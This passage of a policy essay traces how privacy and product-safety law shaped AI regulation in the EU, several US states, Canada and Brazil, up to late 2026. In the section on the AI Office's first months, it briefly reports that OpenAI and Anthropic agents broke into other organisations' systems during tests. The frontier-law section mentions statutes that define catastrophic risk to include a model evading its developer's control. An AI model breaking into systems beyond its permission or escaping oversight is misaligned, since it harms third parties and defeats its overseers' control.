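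The delay is partly due to the AI Act's product safety model, which relies on technical standards that CEN and CENELEC had not finished writing. The GDPR could apply without such standards. Worries about European competitiveness also contributed, and might have caused a delay however the Act was designed.

The omnibus uses terms from product law to decide which systems are exempt from the new duties. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a type and model before the duties begin, it can go on selling the same model unchanged. A significant change in design ends the exemption. This rule is easy to apply to a lift, but a company may update its CV-screening software every few weeks, and someone will have to judge whether each update is significant.

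The omnibus also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Council and Parliament both added the ban to the Commission's proposal in early 2026, around the time people were using Grok to make such images. It applies from 2 December 2026.

For providers, the ban applies if such images are the system's intended purpose, or if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A company therefore cannot escape the ban by describing its product as a general image generator. This departs considerably from the 2021 design, in which a provider's own description of a system largely determined its duties. The rule was easier to write than a general duty to foresee misuse because lawmakers had a specific harm in mind.

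### Is the larger AI Office a lesson from the GDPR?

The AI Office now has exclusive power over AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or another in the same group, developed both. It also supervises AI systems that are part of the very large platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. National authorities still supervise systems in regulated products and those used by the police, border authorities and financial institutions.

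If OpenAI sells a hiring assistant built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the assistant. If a company in Lyon builds one on OpenAI's model, a French authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises only the model.

Under the omnibus, the AI Office can enforce these rules by requesting information, inspecting premises, making a company's promises legally binding, and imposing fines and periodic penalties. The direct model was the Digital Services Act, which gives the Commission largely the same powers and took most of them from EU competition law. The GDPR's influence was at most indirect, through the backlog of GDPR cases in Ireland that had helped to make the Commission the exclusive supervisor of the largest platforms.

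The change also had practical reasons. The AI Office already examines the underlying model, so a separate national investigation of a chatbot built on it would repeat much of the work. Having one supervisor lowers a company's costs, which was the purpose of the omnibus.

The rule about company groups looks like a response to experience with the GDPR, under which a company's choice of headquarters could decide its regulator. Without the rule, a developer could have put its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries and avoided the AI Office's supervision of the chatbot. The record shows that the rule came from the Council, whose March 2026 position went further than the Commission's proposal, but not the Council's reasons for it.

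National governments themselves widened the Commission's power. As with the Digital Services Act, few established regulators had a role to defend, because most countries had not finished appointing their AI authorities.

Two teams within the Commission can still supervise the same chatbot. By October 2026 the Commission had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which made it subject to the Digital Services Act's special duties as well as the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who argues that neither law can replace the other and that the two enforcement teams should connect their risk assessments.

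### The AI Office's first four months

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for testing, order providers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or remove it from the EU market.

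The AI Office opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as lead scientific adviser. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information. Forkast reports over 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about testing and risk reduction. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* interprets the requests as a sign that a cooperative period has ended.

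In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during a developer's own testing.

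The Commission moved about as fast under the Digital Services Act, opening its first case, against X, roughly four months after the largest platforms' duties began.

Members of the European Parliament have criticised the AI Office's performance. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Axel Voss, a German conservative, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to a Politico report that Uuk summarises.

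Before the new powers began, the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models.

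At the end of July the Commission announced 38 more staff for the office, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). In late September the New York Times reported that the safety unit still had only about 40 people, so the recruits had either not arrived or gone elsewhere. The advocacy group Pour Demain estimates that supervising general-purpose models will take at least 160 people by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

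According to the European Parliament's summary, the omnibus requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources. The GDPR has a similar requirement for data protection authorities, but most of them still reported that their budgets were too small. The 2024 Act did not adopt the Digital Services Act's yearly supervision fee.

### Will the GDPR's problems return?

Zhou expects national enforcement of the AI Act to be inconsistent, as the GDPR's has been, because it too depends on authorities with different procedures, priorities and expertise. She thinks the Commission's exclusive supervision of general-purpose models will largely avoid the problem. She wrote in 2025, before the omnibus enlarged the AI Office's role.

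Zhou's evidence on fines is persuasive. Between May 2018 and May 2021, Germany, Spain and Italy imposed more than half of the 2,208 fines under the GDPR, while seven authorities, including Ireland's and Luxembourg's, each imposed fewer than ten. Authorities also calculated turnover differently, and the European Data Protection Board adopted detailed guidance only in 2023. The AI Act likewise leaves most penalties to member states, and Zhou points out that it does not require national authorities to publish their decisions.

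She is less convincing about cases that cross borders. Zhou likens the cooperation between market surveillance authorities to the one-stop shop and worries that, without a lead authority, companies will have to deal with many regulators. But under product law the authorities act in a different order:

1. An authority can investigate a system on its own market, wherever the provider is based.
2. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it.
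3. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban the system in its own country and must tell the Commission and the other states.
4. If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other states must act too.
5. If someone objects, the Commission decides.

The GDPR normally made other authorities wait for a draft from the Irish regulator, but one slow authority cannot hold up the rest under the AI Act. However, a provider may face conflicting demands from several countries until the Commission settles the matter. The AI Act avoids the Irish bottleneck here mainly because its drafters modelled it on product law, which worked this way long before the GDPR.

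For general-purpose models, Zhou is right that a single supervisor cannot contradict its counterparts in other countries. It also doesn't need to pass files between national authorities. But Ireland was often slow in investigations it ran alone, and a shortage of specialists can delay the AI Office in the same way. Appeals may also weaken the AI Office's fines. Zhou notes that companies had paid only about €18 million of the nearly €3 billion in fines Ireland had issued by late 2024, because they need not pay while an appeal is pending.

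The AI Office is also more exposed to politics than the Irish authority because it is part of the Commission. According to Uuk's summary of a September 2026 New York Times report, Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical drawbacks.

Under the one-stop shop, the European Data Protection Board could overrule a lenient regulator, as it did in the Meta case. Article 88 also lacks this safeguard. If the AI Office accepts a weak safety plan from a developer, its scientific panel can warn it and national authorities can ask it to reconsider, but neither can overrule it.

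## 1970 to 2026: American privacy law, state AI laws and frontier-model laws

Congress has never created a general privacy regulator, though it came close in 1974, so the United States had no data protection authorities that could seek to supervise AI. Congress instead passed separate statutes for different kinds of records, and that choice still influences who enforces American rules on AI and which decisions those rules cover.

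### One statute for each kind of record

President Nixon signed the Fair Credit Reporting Act on 26 October 1970, nineteen days after the date of the Hesse act. It covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers, insurers and landlords. Anyone who turns a person down because of such a report must tell them and name the company that supplied it. The person can then see their file and dispute mistakes, which the company normally has 30 days to investigate. Since 2011, lenders have also had to give them the credit score used and the main factors that lowered it. The woman in the SCHUFA case went to court for information, some of which an American lender would have had to send her.

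Within its sector, an American statute can therefore give people more protection than the GDPR, but there are gaps between sectors. The privacy rules that federal health officials wrote under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) bind most doctors, hospitals and health insurers, and the companies that handle records for them. They generally do not apply when someone describes an illness to a chatbot or a fitness app.

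The Privacy Act of 1974 put the HEW committee's fair information practices into law, but only for federal agencies. The Senate had passed a bill that created a privacy commission, while the House bill had none. President Ford opposed the idea, and the compromise was a temporary study commission, which reported in 1977 and closed. A general privacy regulator was therefore a real possibility in 1974, but it became harder to create over time. By the late 1990s, banks, hospitals, schools and credit agencies each had their own statute and supervisors, and lawyers who knew both.

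Later lawmakers also layered new laws around these statutes. The *Colorado Privacy Act*, passed in 2021, exempts data already covered by federal laws on credit reports, banking, health, drivers' records, children's websites and student records.

### The Federal Trade Commission and deleted algorithms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress founded in 1914 to police competition, was the closest thing the United States had to a privacy regulator. Section 5 of its founding act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

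From the late 1990s the FTC treated a broken privacy policy as deception. This let it act against companies that no privacy statute covered, but companies could protect themselves by promising little. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. Instead it obtains an order, typically lasting twenty years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 because it was already under a 2012 order.

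In several privacy cases, the FTC has made companies delete algorithms as well as the data used to build them. The photo storage app Ever used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC made the company delete the pictures and every model built with them. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to delete data from children as young as eight and the models built with it. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and its staff accused innocent customers. Under a 2023 settlement, it had to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and could not use the technology for security for five years.

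The FTC was ordering companies to delete models almost four years before the European Data Protection Board described deletion as a possible last resort in Opinion 28/2024. The FTC had no general privacy statute to enforce, but its reasoning in the Ever case was close to the Board's, since the company had to give up the model because of how it had obtained the data.

The text of Section 5 is broader. Its test for unfairness does not mention personal data, so the FTC could argue that a developer who releases a model without reasonable safeguards is likely to injure consumers substantially. Nobody has tested this argument against a frontier model. The agency's willingness to act also varies with the administration. In 2024 it prohibited the AI writing tool Rytr from offering a service that generated fake reviews, and in December 2025, under new leadership, it set that order aside on the grounds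 that it burdened AI innovation. EU law protects data protection authorities from political direction much better than American law protects the FTC, whose two Democratic commissioners President Trump dismissed in March 2025.

### From the GDPR to Colorado, clause by clause

California passed the first general state privacy act in 2018, Virginia and Colorado followed in 2021, and about twenty states now have one. Colorado is the best example of how privacy law developed into AI law, because the state later passed an AI act and then replaced it.

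The Colorado Privacy Act defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate, analyse or predict someone's economic situation, health, personal preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. The GDPR lists the same items in the same order, but begins with an additional one, performance at work. Colorado had reason to omit that item because its act does not protect people as employees or job applicants. Its drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at the same list and order independently.

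People in Colorado may opt out of profiling "in furtherance of decisions that produce legal or similarly significant effects". That test comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, but Colorado has the opposite default, so a company may profile people until they object. Colorado's act also omits the word "solely", which limits Article 22 to fully automated decisions. Rules that the attorney general adopted in 2023 restored much of that limit by letting a company refuse the opt-out if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision.

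The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, reused much of the Colorado Privacy Act's language on decisions with significant effects. It introduced the term "consequential decision" to the state's statutes, defining it as a decision with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on a person's access to certain services and opportunities, or on their cost. Six of the eight areas it listed were already in the privacy act.

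| | Privacy act, 2021 | AI act, 2024 | Replacement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Any processing of personal data by larger companies | High-risk AI systems | Automated technology that processes personal data |
| Role in the decision | Profiling "in furtherance of" it | "Substantial factor" | Must "materially influence" it |
| Company's own assessment | Before risky processing | Yearly, and after major changes | None |
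| Person's rights | Opt out; see, correct and delete data | Notice, reasons, correction, appeal | Notice, description, correction, human review |
| Who enforces | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Time to fix a breach first | 60 days, until 2025 | None | 60 days, until 2030 |

The 2024 act also referred directly to the privacy act. Anyone using a high-risk system had to tell people about their right to opt out of profiling under the privacy act, where it applied. A company that had already assessed a system under another law could reuse that assessment if it was reasonably similar. This provides a mechanism for path dependence, since companies had built teams for privacy assessments and could keep using them under the new law. Haste probably contributed too. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*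 (2024), shows that the bill passed on 8 May, four weeks after its introduction. The same senator, Robert Rodriguez, sponsored the privacy act, the AI act and the AI act's replacement.

Colorado's AI law classed a system as high-risk if it helped to make certain kinds of decisions about people, which is the kind of test privacy law uses. Akin Gump's *Colorado Passes New Watershed AI Consumer Protection Bill* instead likens the law to the EU AI Act because both sort systems by risk. The term "high-risk" and the definition of an AI system do resemble the European text, but Colorado required no conformity assessment, technical standards or CE mark. The bill also closely followed one from Connecticut that failed the same spring. The law's core duty had other origins. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which combines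 the language of negligence with that of civil rights law.

### How Colorado's AI act came undone

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Legislators could not agree on how to improve it. A special session in August 2025 only moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to an update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

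On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, the developer of Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general over the state's AI discrimination law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. It argued that the law made developers distort their models' outputs and "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026).

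Colorado's attorney general then joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, because the legislature expected to change the law. HR Dive (2026) reports that a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the end of April, and that xAI would renew its challenge within 28 days of the state adopting new rules or a new law. The legislature passed the replacement on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later.

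The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) calls the old law the Anti-Discrimination in AI Act and the new one the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, names that describe the change well. The new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. State law against discrimination still applies, and the new act sets out how courts should divide fault between a developer and the company that used its system.

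Suppose an employer in Denver rejects a job applicant after software ranks her low. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, from 1 January 2027:

1. The employer must have told her that it uses such software. A prominent public notice is enough.
2. Within 30 days of the decision, it must describe in plain language what it decided and what part the software played.
3. It must also tell her how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data it used.
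4. She can have factual errors corrected, but the right does not extend to "opinions, predictions, scores".
5. She can ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence, have the authority to change the result and not simply adopt the software's output.

She cannot sue under the act, but she can complain to the attorney general. Before taking action, the attorney general must give the employer 60 days to fix any breach that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act's first budget year and assumed the work would need two fifths of one post, less than the official and typist who worked for Hesse's first commissioner.

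The replacement is closer to privacy law than the 2024 act was. It uses the privacy act's definition of personal data and does not cover technology that uses no personal data. This changes little for most decisions, because an employer can hardly judge an applicant without information about her. But the definition excludes information that people have made public themselves, so the replacement may not cover software that scores applicants only on their public posts.

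The law also reflects statutes from the 1970s. A lender that sends the refusal notice required by federal credit law does not have to send a second one if the first contains the same information. Schools may use their procedures under the federal student records act, and hospitals are largely exempt except as employers. Mondaq's account of the work group behind the draft shows that it included such combined notices from the start.

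Familiarity, cost and litigation may each explain why the privacy parts of the act survived when the rest did not. Notices, corrections and reviews had been used for decades under credit law, while few companies had ever run an anti-discrimination programme for software. These duties also cost little to meet. The lawsuit's equal protection claim was aimed at the duty to prevent discrimination, so dropping that duty removed what the claim challenged. The timing suggests that cost and litigation mattered more than familiarity, though both worked against the parts of the act with the least history.

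Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the rules are likely to matter outside Colorado because the act covers some data that California's rules on automated decisions exempt. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI's suit was still open in October and enforcement was still suspended.

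### California's privacy agency

California is the exception to the American pattern. Its voters approved Proposition 24 in November 2020, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency, with a five-member board and a guaranteed budget. The measure told the agency to write rules on people's rights to learn about automated decision-making and to opt out of it, which gave the agency authority over some uses of AI two years before ChatGPT was released.

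The early drafts covered technology that substantially helped a human make a decision, as well as profiling for advertising and the use of personal data to train certain AI systems. Businesses objected to the cost, and Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency in April 2025 about unintended consequences. The board adopted a much narrower text that July. Its rules on automated decisions apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in finance, housing, education, employment and health care.

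Under the California agency's rules, a human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. European regulators had read the word "solely" in Article 22 similarly. Like the EU's negotiators on the GDPR, the agency started with a wider limit and ended with the French limit of 1978. That is better evidence of a recurring business interest than of inheritance, since the agency had no existing rule of its own to preserve.

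From January 2027, companies must notify people before using such technology, explain how it works on request and in many cases let them opt out. They may refuse the opt-out if they offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. A separate duty to assess risks also covers training on personal data for certain purposes, such as face recognition. Companies must report on these assessments to the agency every year from 2028, which the GDPR does not require.

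### Frontier laws with a different ancestry

In February 2024, while the agency was still revising its drafts, the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that drew almost nothing from privacy law. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The operations threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used emergency powers over defence production to make developers report on their largest models. The bill covered weapons, attacks on infrastructure and serious crimes committed by models with little human oversight, whether or not personal data were involved.

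The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size, regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Privacy law and the EU's list of high-risk uses rely on these criteria, which miss a model that is dangerous in any setting. His argument that smaller models might prove equally dangerous was sounder. Technology companies and several members of Congress from California had also lobbied for the veto, so the reasons in his message may not have been decisive.

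After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which state senator Scott Wiener had based partly on their report. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker.

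| | Colorado, 2026 act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Personal data materially influence a decision about someone | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely as SB 53 |
| Risks named | Loss of a job, loan, home or similar | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage from weapons, cyberattacks or a model's own conduct | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons, unsupervised crimes or loss of control | Largely as SB 53 |
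| Main duties | Notice, description, correction, review | Safety plan, reasonable care, means of shutdown, yearly outside audit | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models and internal use | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report to a new state office |
| Incident deadline | None | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general; the new office is in the Department of Financial Services |

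SB 53's binding definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, while the EU mentions such problems only in a recital. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to report to the state every few months on catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. The comparison supports the view that older laws shaped the EU's vocabulary. California's legislators wrote at about the same time and drew on much the same research, but they had no product safety act or platform act to fit their text into, so they could name the dangers directly.

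This freedom did not produce strong duties. Under SB 53, a developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, publishes that decision and faces a penalty of up to $1 million for departing from it. This resembles the FTC's treatment of privacy policies, and even more closely a 2003 California statute that required websites to post a privacy policy and follow it. The resemblance does not prove that SB 53 borrowed from privacy law. The more obvious explanation is that it wrote into law the leading developers' existing practice of voluntarily publishing safety frameworks. It has the same weakness as the privacy rules, however, because a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less.

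Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes as modelled on those of California and New York. The law also requires independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). SB 1047 had included audits, but SB 53 dropped them. States have begun copying the previous state's definitions and adjusting the duties. The risk is that they all copy the same threshold too. Under SB 53, a state department must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

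### Pre-emption: the same quarrel twice

Federal law can displace state law, an effect American lawyers call *pre-emption*. Congress decides how far this goes. The health privacy rules under HIPAA let states set stricter rules, while the Fair Credit Reporting Act blocks state rules on several subjects.

Two attempts at a general privacy law failed largely over this question. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53 to 2. It would have made large companies assess the harm their algorithms might do and replaced most state privacy acts. California's privacy agency, then less than two years old, voted to oppose it, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, declined to bring it to a vote as it stood. Europe's data protection authorities had defended their position against the Commission in the same way in 2012.

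The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 offered a similar trade. Its first draft let people opt out of algorithms that made consequential decisions, but its sponsors dropped this clause in June to try to win Republican votes. House leaders still opposed the bill, and the committee cancelled its session minutes before it was due to start. Each failed federal bill left states more room to pass their own laws, which created more opponents of pre-emption, including the attorneys general who enforced those laws.

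When the argument over pre-emption moved to AI in 2025, its supporters first tried to block state laws without offering federal rules in exchange. In May the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed in December.

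President Trump signed an executive order that same month. An executive order cannot cancel state laws, so this one directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court through a new AI Litigation Task Force. It also singled out Colorado's act for criticism. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg attributes the department's intervention in the xAI case to that policy. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls the intervention the administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI.

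Lawsuits are a slow way to challenge state AI laws. Colorado changed its law before any judge had ruled on the constitutional claims against it. xAI also sued Minnesota over a ban on tools that make realistic nude images of people. A federal judge refused to block the ban in September 2026, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

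Congress has meanwhile returned to the idea of pairing federal AI rules with limits on state law. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page House draft, the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

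A freeze on laws about *development* would mainly affect statutes like SB 53 and RAISE, and less clearly Colorado's, which covers the use of software in decisions. The states would first lose their newest laws, which deal with the largest risks. Whether that is a loss overall depends on the audits that replace them. Twice-yearly audits would be a stronger duty than anything in SB 53, if Congress gave an agency the staff to act on the results. The draft has no general regulator to build on. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that it would write current federal programmes into law and spread the work widely across government.

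Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block models would exceed anything in the state acts and most of what the AI Office can do before a release. The draft was one of dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

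By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and the state laws remained in place. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects November's midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state rules but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A new Congress meets in January 2027, when Colorado's replacement act, California's rules on automated decisions and New York's RAISE Act are due to start applying.

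## 2021 to 2026: Canada, Brazil, China and South Korea start from different laws

Canada, Brazil, China and South Korea all began to regulate AI in these years, and none of them had the EU's product safety framework. Comparing them with the EU is a rough test of how much Europe's older laws shaped its AI rules.

| | Canada | Brazil | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main earlier law | Privacy act, 2000 | Data protection act, 2018 | Internet content rules, from 2000 | Data protection act, 2011 |
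| Body in charge of AI | Industry minister in the lapsed bill; a new digital commission in the pending ones | Data protection authority as coordinator, in a pending bill | Internet regulator | Science ministry |
| What the AI rules cover | High-impact systems (lapsed); large chatbots (pending) | Systems by level of risk, with rights for people affected | Services offered to the public | High-impact systems, generative AI, very large models |
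| Frontier risks | Not addressed directly | "Systemic risk", defined mainly through rights | In standards and guidance | Safety duties above a compute threshold |

### Canada puts its AI act in a privacy bill

Canada's privacy law for companies dates from 2000. The Privacy Commissioner, who reports directly to Parliament, can investigate companies under it but cannot fine them. A first bill to replace the law lapsed in 2021. The second, Bill C-27 of June 2022, had three parts: a new privacy act, a tribunal to impose penalties, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). According to Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, AIDA surprised many people, and the government had hardly consulted industry or civil society about it.

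According to DLA Piper (2026), AIDA would have required companies to assess the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, keep records and publish descriptions of the systems. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. It defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. Damage to an election or a payment system would have counted only if it harmed particular people in one of these ways. Privacy law also focuses on the individual, but so does negligence law, so the privacy bill is only one possible source of this focus.

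Pairing AIDA with privacy reform let the government propose an AI law five months before ChatGPT appeared, inside a bill it already wanted to pass. The opposition objected that AI was a separate subject, and in November 2022 the Speaker of the House of Commons gave the AI part its own vote, but both parts still went to the same committee. In late 2023 the minister proposed duties for general-purpose systems and a list of high-impact uses. These changes would have brought AIDA closer to the EU's draft, but the committee took up the privacy part first and stalled over the proposed tribunal.

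On 6 January 2025 the government ended the parliamentary session, and every unfinished bill lapsed (Gowling WLG, 2025). A separate AI bill would have lapsed too. Pairing AIDA with privacy legislation did delay it, because disagreement among members about a privacy tribunal held up the AI rules. But I doubt AIDA would have passed quickly alone, since its critics thought it left too much to regulations and gave enforcement to the minister responsible for promoting the industry.

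In June 2026 the Canadian government separated privacy reform from AI regulation. Bill C-36, the third attempt at privacy reform in six years according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), has no successor to AIDA. It does keep a duty to explain certain automated decisions, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada’s Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law*. The new chatbot rules are in a platform bill, the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), which the government introduced a few days earlier.

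Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly". The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) mentions measures against harmful content and protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. Large chatbots, like large social media platforms, would need a digital safety plan that satisfies a new Digital Safety Commission (MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026)). These provisions concern what users read, so they would do little about a model that a company uses only internally, or about the theft of its weights.

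Bill C-36 would also give the new commission the Privacy Commissioner's powers over companies. Geist (2026), in *Canada’s Digital Super-Regulator*, calls this a serious loss of independence, because the cabinet would appoint the commission's five members. He knows of no other democracy that gives one body both private-sector privacy and online harms, and he asks whether the EU would still consider Canadian privacy law adequate. A single regulator could make sense, since a chatbot that advises a teenager raises both kinds of problem. But Geist contrasts Canada with Europe, where the EU's Charter protects independent data protection authorities, so the European Commission could not simply have moved their work elsewhere. In Canada, a majority government can propose to do that even to a regulator with a quarter of a century of experience.

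Neither bill is law. The House committee will take up amendments to C-34 in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca, and Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) showed no debate on the privacy bill by late July. An opposition member cited a government estimate in the House that the commission may take 12 to 18 months or more after adoption to start work (Geist (2026), *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Until then Canada relies on its existing privacy law, federal rules for government departments, sector regulators and provincial laws such as Ontario's Bill 194 (Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What’s Next After AIDA?*).

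### Brazil's data protection authority asks for the job

The GDPR inspired Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018 (Crum, 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*). The Brazilian law lets people demand a review of decisions based solely on automated processing. Congress wanted a human to carry out the review, but President Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019. The National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) enforces the law.

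In 2021 Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed a short AI bill that set out principles and left supervision to existing sector regulators. The Senate instead asked a commission of jurists for a new draft. Several members were data protection scholars, including the rapporteur, Laura Schertel Mendes, and the commission's draft became Bill 2338 of 2023. It sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does, but also gives the people they affect rights to information, explanation, challenge and human review. The maximum fine, 50 million reais or 2 per cent of turnover, uses the same figures as the data protection law.

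The jurists' draft left the choice of supervisor to the government, and the ANPD argued early for the role. Its staff published an analysis of how the bill overlapped with data protection law, which a law journal reprinted (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023, *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados*). In May 2024 the ANPD proposed amendments and described itself as the most suitable body to lead, citing its constitutional mandate and technical and regulatory expertise (ANPD, 2024). A month later a Senate committee's draft made it the coordinator of a national system of AI regulators, according to DataGuidance's *Brazil*. Banking, health and other regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors, and the ANPD would supervise it in sectors without a regulator.

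In July 2024 the ANPD ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users and let them object. The case came too late to explain the committee's choice, but it may have helped the ANPD keep its position when the Senate passed the bill that December.

Europe's data protection authorities made almost the same argument in the same summer, and most governments ignored them. In Brazil, people who knew data protection law well drafted the bill, and no rival agency had a similar claim. The ANPD was also young and looking for a larger role. This is decent evidence of path dependence, because the earlier law had created both the agency that asked for the work and many of the experts who wrote the bill.

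Opponents answered that the ANPD's expertise is in personal data, which most AI applications do not involve. A presentation on the website of the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house, makes this argument and proposes that ministries regulate AI instead, once they have trained staff. It gives no figures to support "most", and many of the uses that worry legislators, such as credit scoring, depend on personal data. The objection is much stronger for frontier models, whose worst misuse need not involve personal data.

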